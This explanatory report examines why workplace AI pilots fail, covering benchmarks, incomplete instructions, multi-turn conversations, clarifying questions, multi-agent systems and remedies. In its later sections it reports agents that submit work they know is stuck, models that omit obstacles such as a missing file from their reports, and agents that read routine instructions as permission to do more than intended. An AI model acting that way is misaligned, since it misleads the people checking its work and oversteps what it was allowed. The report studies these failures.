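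OpenAI warns that the checks in such tests can also reject good solutions, because programmers wrote them to confirm one particular change. The original problem descriptions were also often one part of a long conversation between people, so they may leave out what was settled later. In a small sample, METR found that the checks had wrongly rejected acceptable work on only one problem out of 27. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI nonetheless cites checks that reject correct solutions as one of its two reasons for no longer using SWE-bench Verified. The other is that the test is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its problems or answers in training.

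METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would revise the work after the maintainers' comments. METR also expects better instructions to remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the share of unwanted code may have changed since.

### Old surveys and new models

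The best-known surveys of failed pilots describe work done with much weaker models. S&P Global's respondents answered in late 2024, when GPT-4o was one of the leading models. OpenAI estimated that a company using GPT-4o for tasks like those in GDPval, with experts reviewing all its output, would have lost time. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, the same pilot would have saved some time. Project NANDA finished its interviews two months before GPT-5 came out. A few months later, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index could still complete only one project in forty.

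Some of those pilots probably failed because of capability limits that newer models have overcome, whatever reasons executives gave at the time. The scores aren't enough to tell how many. Many companies were piloting easier tasks, such as summarising documents, that the models of 2024 could already do fairly well. And in McKinsey's surveys, the share of respondents who saw any effect of AI on profit did not rise between 2025 and 2026, although the models improved a great deal. If weak models had been the main obstacle, that share would probably have started rising, unless companies take more than a year to replace what they bought. A company that gave up on a pilot in 2024 can check cheaply whether a capability limit was to blame by running its old test cases through a current model.

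### Work that arrives without a brief

An AI's score on tasks with complete briefs does not predict its performance in a workplace without them. The experts who graded GDPval considered 89% of its tasks well specified. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that working out what the task is often takes effort in real jobs, and that they left out tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge or on talking to other people.

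OpenAI tested how much the detail in the requests matters by rewriting them to 42% of their original length on average. The short versions left out where in the files to find particular data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on them, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. OpenAI used an earlier version of the tasks for this test, so the results cannot be compared with the main scores. The professionals whose work was used for comparison knew the job and did not need the missing details. That makes the comparison uneven, but it resembles an office, where the alternative to AI is a colleague who already knows which spreadsheet to open.

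Freelance projects may be even better specified than most, because a client who hires a stranger has to write down what a colleague would already know. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded projects that required conversation with the client, and went back to freelancers for missing details and files. One could therefore reasonably object that the Remote Labor Index is weak evidence about ordinary office work, where the whole request may be "can you do the usual summary by Thursday?"

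But good briefs make the index useful for separating causes. When an agent has the brief and all the files and still fails, that is much stronger evidence of a capability limit than the same failure in an office would be. The objection does weaken the index as a predictor of real pilots, which may do worse than it suggests because people leave things out of their requests. Pilots may also do better, because staff can correct a flawed draft that the index would count as a failure, and because reading a contract may be easier for current models than animating an advertisement.

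Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, has tested AI models on its own work, where they have to find much of the context themselves. It gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the scoring guides (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a later article, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch tested six models, including those two, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

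The 65% average measures how fully the models met the tasks' requirements, not how many tasks they finished. An article that meets two-thirds of its requirements may still need a person to research it again, and lawyers would still have to read a contract in full if a report on it missed every third unusual clause. Eleven tasks at one organisation are also too few to predict results elsewhere, and an average score does not show whether a model lost points for lack of skill or lack of context.

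## What happens when AI agents are given incomplete instructions

GPT-5 did worse on GDPval tasks when the requests were shortened, and many office requests are just as short. An AI agent can therefore fail at a job it is able to do because its instructions are incomplete. This is specification mismatch in a single instruction, and it can go unnoticed until somebody uses the result.

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop where payments keep timing out. The owner asks a coding agent to add a module that retries them, but the shop's records show that a payment that timed out has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge customers twice.

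### Why instructions leave things out

The shop owner left out a requirement because she did not know about it. More often, people leave things out because they share context with their colleagues. The lawyers in the contract example would not explain the company's standard terms to each other. People also have standards they recognise but seldom put into words, such as how much detail makes a report tedious. Some wishes form only when a person sees a result. A manager who asks for a chart of sales may decide on seeing it that she wants sales by region. So instructions, like the incomplete contracts discussed earlier, have gaps even when the writer is careful.

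Liu and colleagues examined 100 records of people working with coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that people added afterwards, the agent could have inferred 52% from the project's files, but the rest had to come from a person.

People also spread their requests across a conversation. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) reports that in about half of the conversations studied, part of the request appeared only in messages before the last one. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed real conversations between clients and freelance programmers and found that, on average, 69.2% of the requirements missing from the first request came out in the first quarter of the recorded exchange.

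### When a prompt omits a requirement

A company that builds a tool on a language model writes a prompt, a standing set of instructions that has to work for every user. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how often models meet requirements missing from their prompts when explaining computer code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. For each task, they collected 20 requirements that at least one of three human reviewers thought important, such as warning travellers about the weather. They included ten of the 20 in each prompt and checked the output against all 20.

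Leaving a requirement out of the instructions lowered accuracy on it by 22.6% on average. But in 41.1% of cases, the model met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. Models were good at guessing requirements about format (70.7%) and poor at guessing those that apply only in certain situations (22.9%), such as the weather warning. A short test could easily miss failures on these situational requirements because the situation may not come up.

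When a model has to guess a requirement, its performance is also less stable across updates. When a supplier updated a model, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. A company could approve a pilot because the model happened to do something nobody had asked for, and lose that behaviour in production a few months later.

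Models follow each requirement less reliably when a prompt states many of them. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one given, but GPT-4o met each requirement 85.0% of the time on average when given 19 at once. If the misses were independent, all 19 would be right in about 5% of outputs, compared with 78% at the higher rate. Yang and colleagues tested which requirements the model already met by default and deleted those, which shortened the prompts by more than 40% and raised average accuracy by 3.8%. Developers are not good at identifying these requirements without testing, since models would have guessed 65.2% of the requirements in the developers' own prompts without being told. The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably follow long lists better.

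### When the task arrives in pieces

A user can also give the model everything it needs, but over several messages. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. They tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

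One example is a school maths problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. In the version split across five messages, the melting is only mentioned in the last one. A model that answers before then will give three hours. The correct answer is five hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour and Jay gains only 12.

The models' performance fell by 39% on average when they received the task in pieces. When they received the same pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the loss came mostly from spreading the pieces over several messages, not from rewording the task. The models tended to answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions and build on their own wrong answers. Their best runs were only 16% worse than when they received the whole task at once, but the difference between their best and worst runs more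 than doubled. A pilot team that watched a few good conversations would therefore have no reason to expect the bad ones.

Laban and colleagues also tried repeating what the user had already said. The table shows GPT-4o's average score out of 100 on four of the tasks.

| How the instruction reached GPT-4o | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message, as a list | 90.9 |
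| One piece per message | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, each repeating the earlier ones | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then a final message with all of them | 76.6 |

Even the final recap did not restore the score, apparently because the model's earlier answers were still in the conversation. A user who has changed direction several times may do better to write out the full request in a new chat.

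These conversations are artificial. Real users seldom give facts one at a time, and many would object to a wrong assumption, whereas the simulated user just supplied the next piece. But real users change their minds, which the simulation did not allow. GPT-4o and its smaller version became much less reliable even when the researchers split the instruction into only two messages.

Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards and found an average loss of 33%, down from 39%. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same benchmark on five models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100 and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. They then replayed the conversations, replacing each of the model's earlier replies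 with "Acknowledged". On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this fixed 303 of 595 failures but caused 195 of 1,329 successes to fail. A model's earlier replies can therefore mislead it, but deleting them all also removes useful work.

Vague messages also make poor search queries for company tools that search internal documents before answering. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split 750 questions into clues and tested ten models with seven search methods. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the tool searched with the whole conversation so far, and by 16.3% when it searched with only the latest message. The search method that did best on complete questions lost the most points. A company that chooses its tool by testing complete questions might therefore miss the one that works best in conversation.

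### Whether agents ask

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents notice gaps in their instructions and ask about them. It used 300 tasks, half in software and half in querying databases, each with three to five pieces of information removed or obscured. One task asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining quick. The agent could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about one of the missing pieces. The benchmark included only tasks that agents almost never passed by guessing. The table gives the results for the database tasks, with three attempts at each.

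| Model | Passed with all the information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

An agent passed a task only if it resolved every gap in the instructions, so even one that asked about 61% of the gaps failed most tasks. No model passed more than 9.4% of the software tasks, although the models passed between 67% and 85% when given full information. The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude did so more often, but in 45% of one group of its failures it recognised that it was stuck and submitted the work anyway.

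Trinh and colleagues blame this silent guessing for much of "the >90% failure rate reported in enterprise agent pilots". However, the paper they cite for that rate tests agents on business scenarios rather than counting pilots. Their own experiment does show that agents that can do a job often don't ask for what they need, and that training can help. After they rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions and penalised irrelevant ones, it asked better questions and passed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks.

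Agents do much better when their instructions require them to ask questions. For SWE-Clar, Li and colleagues adapted 100 software jobs from Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. Each agent received an incomplete request, questioned a simulated client until satisfied, and then built the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the jobs, Claude Opus 5 passed 63% and the weakest of nine models passed 39%. GPT-6 Astra also scored 87.5% on a quiz about what the client wanted, so some of its failures must have come from building the software rather than misunderstanding the client. It may have had a slight advantage, because the researchers used it to extract the requirements from the original conversations.

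### When the person does not know either

Asking the shop owner would not have prevented the problem, because the owner did not know that payments went through after timing out. Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks of this kind. Each has five requirements, and the first instruction states at most two of them and often none. The agent can discover all five by reading the project's records or running its code. If the work fails, a simulated user describes what went wrong, such as a customer paying twice, and the agent can try again, with up to four attempts in total.

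| Model | Passed with the full instruction | Passed at first attempt with the partial one | Passed within four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 78.1% | 10.9% | 31.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 59.4% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 62.5% |

The evidence was available in every task, but the agents often did not use it. Liu and colleagues found that the agent had mishandled evidence in 72 of the 100 failed attempts they examined. In 21 of the 100, the agent's own test showed the fault, but the agent did not fix it in any of its four attempts. In others, the agent fixed the one case the user had complained about but not the rule that caused it, like a shop that refunds one customer it charged twice but keeps charging others twice. Having an agent write a plan first did not raise the pass rate for any of the three models tested this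 way.

Agents met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on their first attempt when the prompt told them to treat the request as evidence of what the user needed than when it told them to follow the request literally. They had more difficulty with research tasks, where breaking an unstated rule, such as one about the range of a measurement, does not cause a crash.

### What goes wrong when agents work together

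Some companies divide a job among several agents, which then have to instruct one another. Cemri and colleagues (2025) published the best-known classification of how such systems fail. According to a summary in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), they used more than 1,600 records of seven popular systems and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, such as ambiguous specifications and unclear roles; breakdowns between agents; and inadequate checking of the result. The summary reports that 79% of the failures came from specification and coordination rather than limitations of the underlying model.

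The 79% combines two of the groups, so it is not the share of failures caused by poor specification, and it may include failures caused by capability limits. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the study, lists an agent ignoring its task or role as one of the 14 kinds of failure, and this can happen even when the instructions are clear. Sorting failures by where they appear also cannot show that a stronger model would have failed too. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure because the causes often interact.

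Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough. In a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they compare these systems to organisations of capable people that fail because their structure is flawed. However, in the earlier version of their paper, they also found that clearer role definitions and better orchestration were not enough on their own.

### How companies keep agents on track

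Teams that get agents into regular use mostly avoid giving them open-ended instructions. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or a pilot. Of the deployed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had fixed the sequence of work in advance. One agent that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks.

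Short runs limit the damage from a wrong assumption. If an agent has a 3% chance of making one at each step, it will make at least one in 26% of ten-step runs and 78% of fifty-step runs. When the sequence of steps is fixed, the developers have also already supplied much of the missing context. People wrote 79% of the prompts, some with an AI's help, and 74% of the teams relied on people to check the output.

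Reliability was still the teams' biggest problem. Some also kept old models running because newer ones broke their workflows, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding that unstated behaviour can change with an update. But Pan and colleagues studied systems that had survived, which they found mostly through their own professional contacts. Without a comparison group of abandoned agents, the study cannot show that short runs caused the success. It also finished in November 2025, and many teams may allow longer runs now that models are better.

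People can check an agent's work only if the agent reports what happened. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) says that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. If the contract tool could not open an appendix that removes the cap on liability, and reported no unusual terms, the lawyer would have no reason to look further. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, so a company that uses the models in another product should probably add similar instructions and test them on a task with a file deliberately missing.

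### Three remedies and what they cost

The contract tool could get a complete brief, use the company's files to work out what the lawyers want, or ask them. Which of these works depends on why the requirement is missing.

| Why it is missing | Fuller instructions | Inferring | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues all know it | Work if the writer remembers what outsiders don't know | Works if the tool can read the standard terms | Works if somebody who knows is available |
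| People cannot easily put it into words | Work better with examples of good reports | Works if the tool can see past reports | Works if the tool offers choices |
| Nobody has formed the wish yet | Cannot help | Is guesswork | Works only once the lawyers have a draft to react to |
| The person has the facts wrong | Repeat the mistake | Works if the records show the truth | Gets the same wrong answer |

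More detailed instructions take longer to write, and a model is more likely to neglect some items in a long list. Detailed instructions suit repeated work, because a company can reuse a good brief for hundreds of contracts. For a single request, writing everything down may take longer than doing the job.

Asking questions takes up other people's time. Suppose each question takes a lawyer three minutes to answer and a wrong guess leads to an hour of rework. The tool should then ask when it has more than a 5% chance of guessing wrong. If half its questions are irrelevant, as in Trinh and colleagues' tests, each useful answer takes six minutes and the threshold rises to 10%. Asking still takes little time at that rate, unless the tool interrupts people fifty times a day or the person who can answer is away until Monday.

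Inferring what the user meant takes the least effort from the user, but the agent's mistakes are then the hardest to see, because the user did not know there was a choice. Agents can also infer too much. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents had read routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone had meant. A company that tells an agent to look for the purpose behind a request therefore needs to limit what the agent can change, for example by letting the contract tool suggest new wording but not send it to the supplier.

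Showing people an early draft helps most when they do not yet know what they want, but they then give their instructions in pieces, which models handle badly. A lawyer can avoid much of the resulting drop in performance by using the draft to write a complete brief, then giving that brief to the tool in a new conversation.

### How far better models close the gap

Better models guess more of what people leave out, but they still need complete instructions. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the reasoning model o3-mini guessed 44.7% of the unstated requirements, about a fifth more than a weaker open model. The loss from staged conversations shrank only slightly between the two rounds of Laban's tests. In Liu and colleagues' tests, MiMo-v2.6-Flash had the highest pass rate on full instructions, at 82.8%, but passed only 18.8% on partial ones, less than three models it had beaten on full instructions.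 Those tests did not include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which may do considerably better.

Liu and colleagues' results also give a rough estimate of how many failures came from capability limits and how many from incomplete instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 36% of the tasks even with every requirement written down, which is a capability limit. Assuming that it would also pass with the full instruction any task it passed with the partial one, it failed another 53% only when the instruction was incomplete and passed the remaining 11% either way. These shares don't represent ordinary office work, because the researchers designed every task to have a gap. But a company can make the same calculation for its own pilot by writing complete briefs for the failed cases and rerunning the same model.

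The failures in the middle group, like the lawyers' unwanted summaries, are hard to classify because either a better brief or a better model would have fixed them. As models improve, a brief that was too vague for one may be good enough for the next, so the same failure could be blamed on a bad objective in 2025 and on a weak model in 2027.

This applies only when the AI can find the missing information. If the contract tool can open the manufacturer's standard terms, a better model may well compare each contract with them without being asked. But no model can infer that the head of legal decided last week to accept longer payment terms from one supplier and told nobody.
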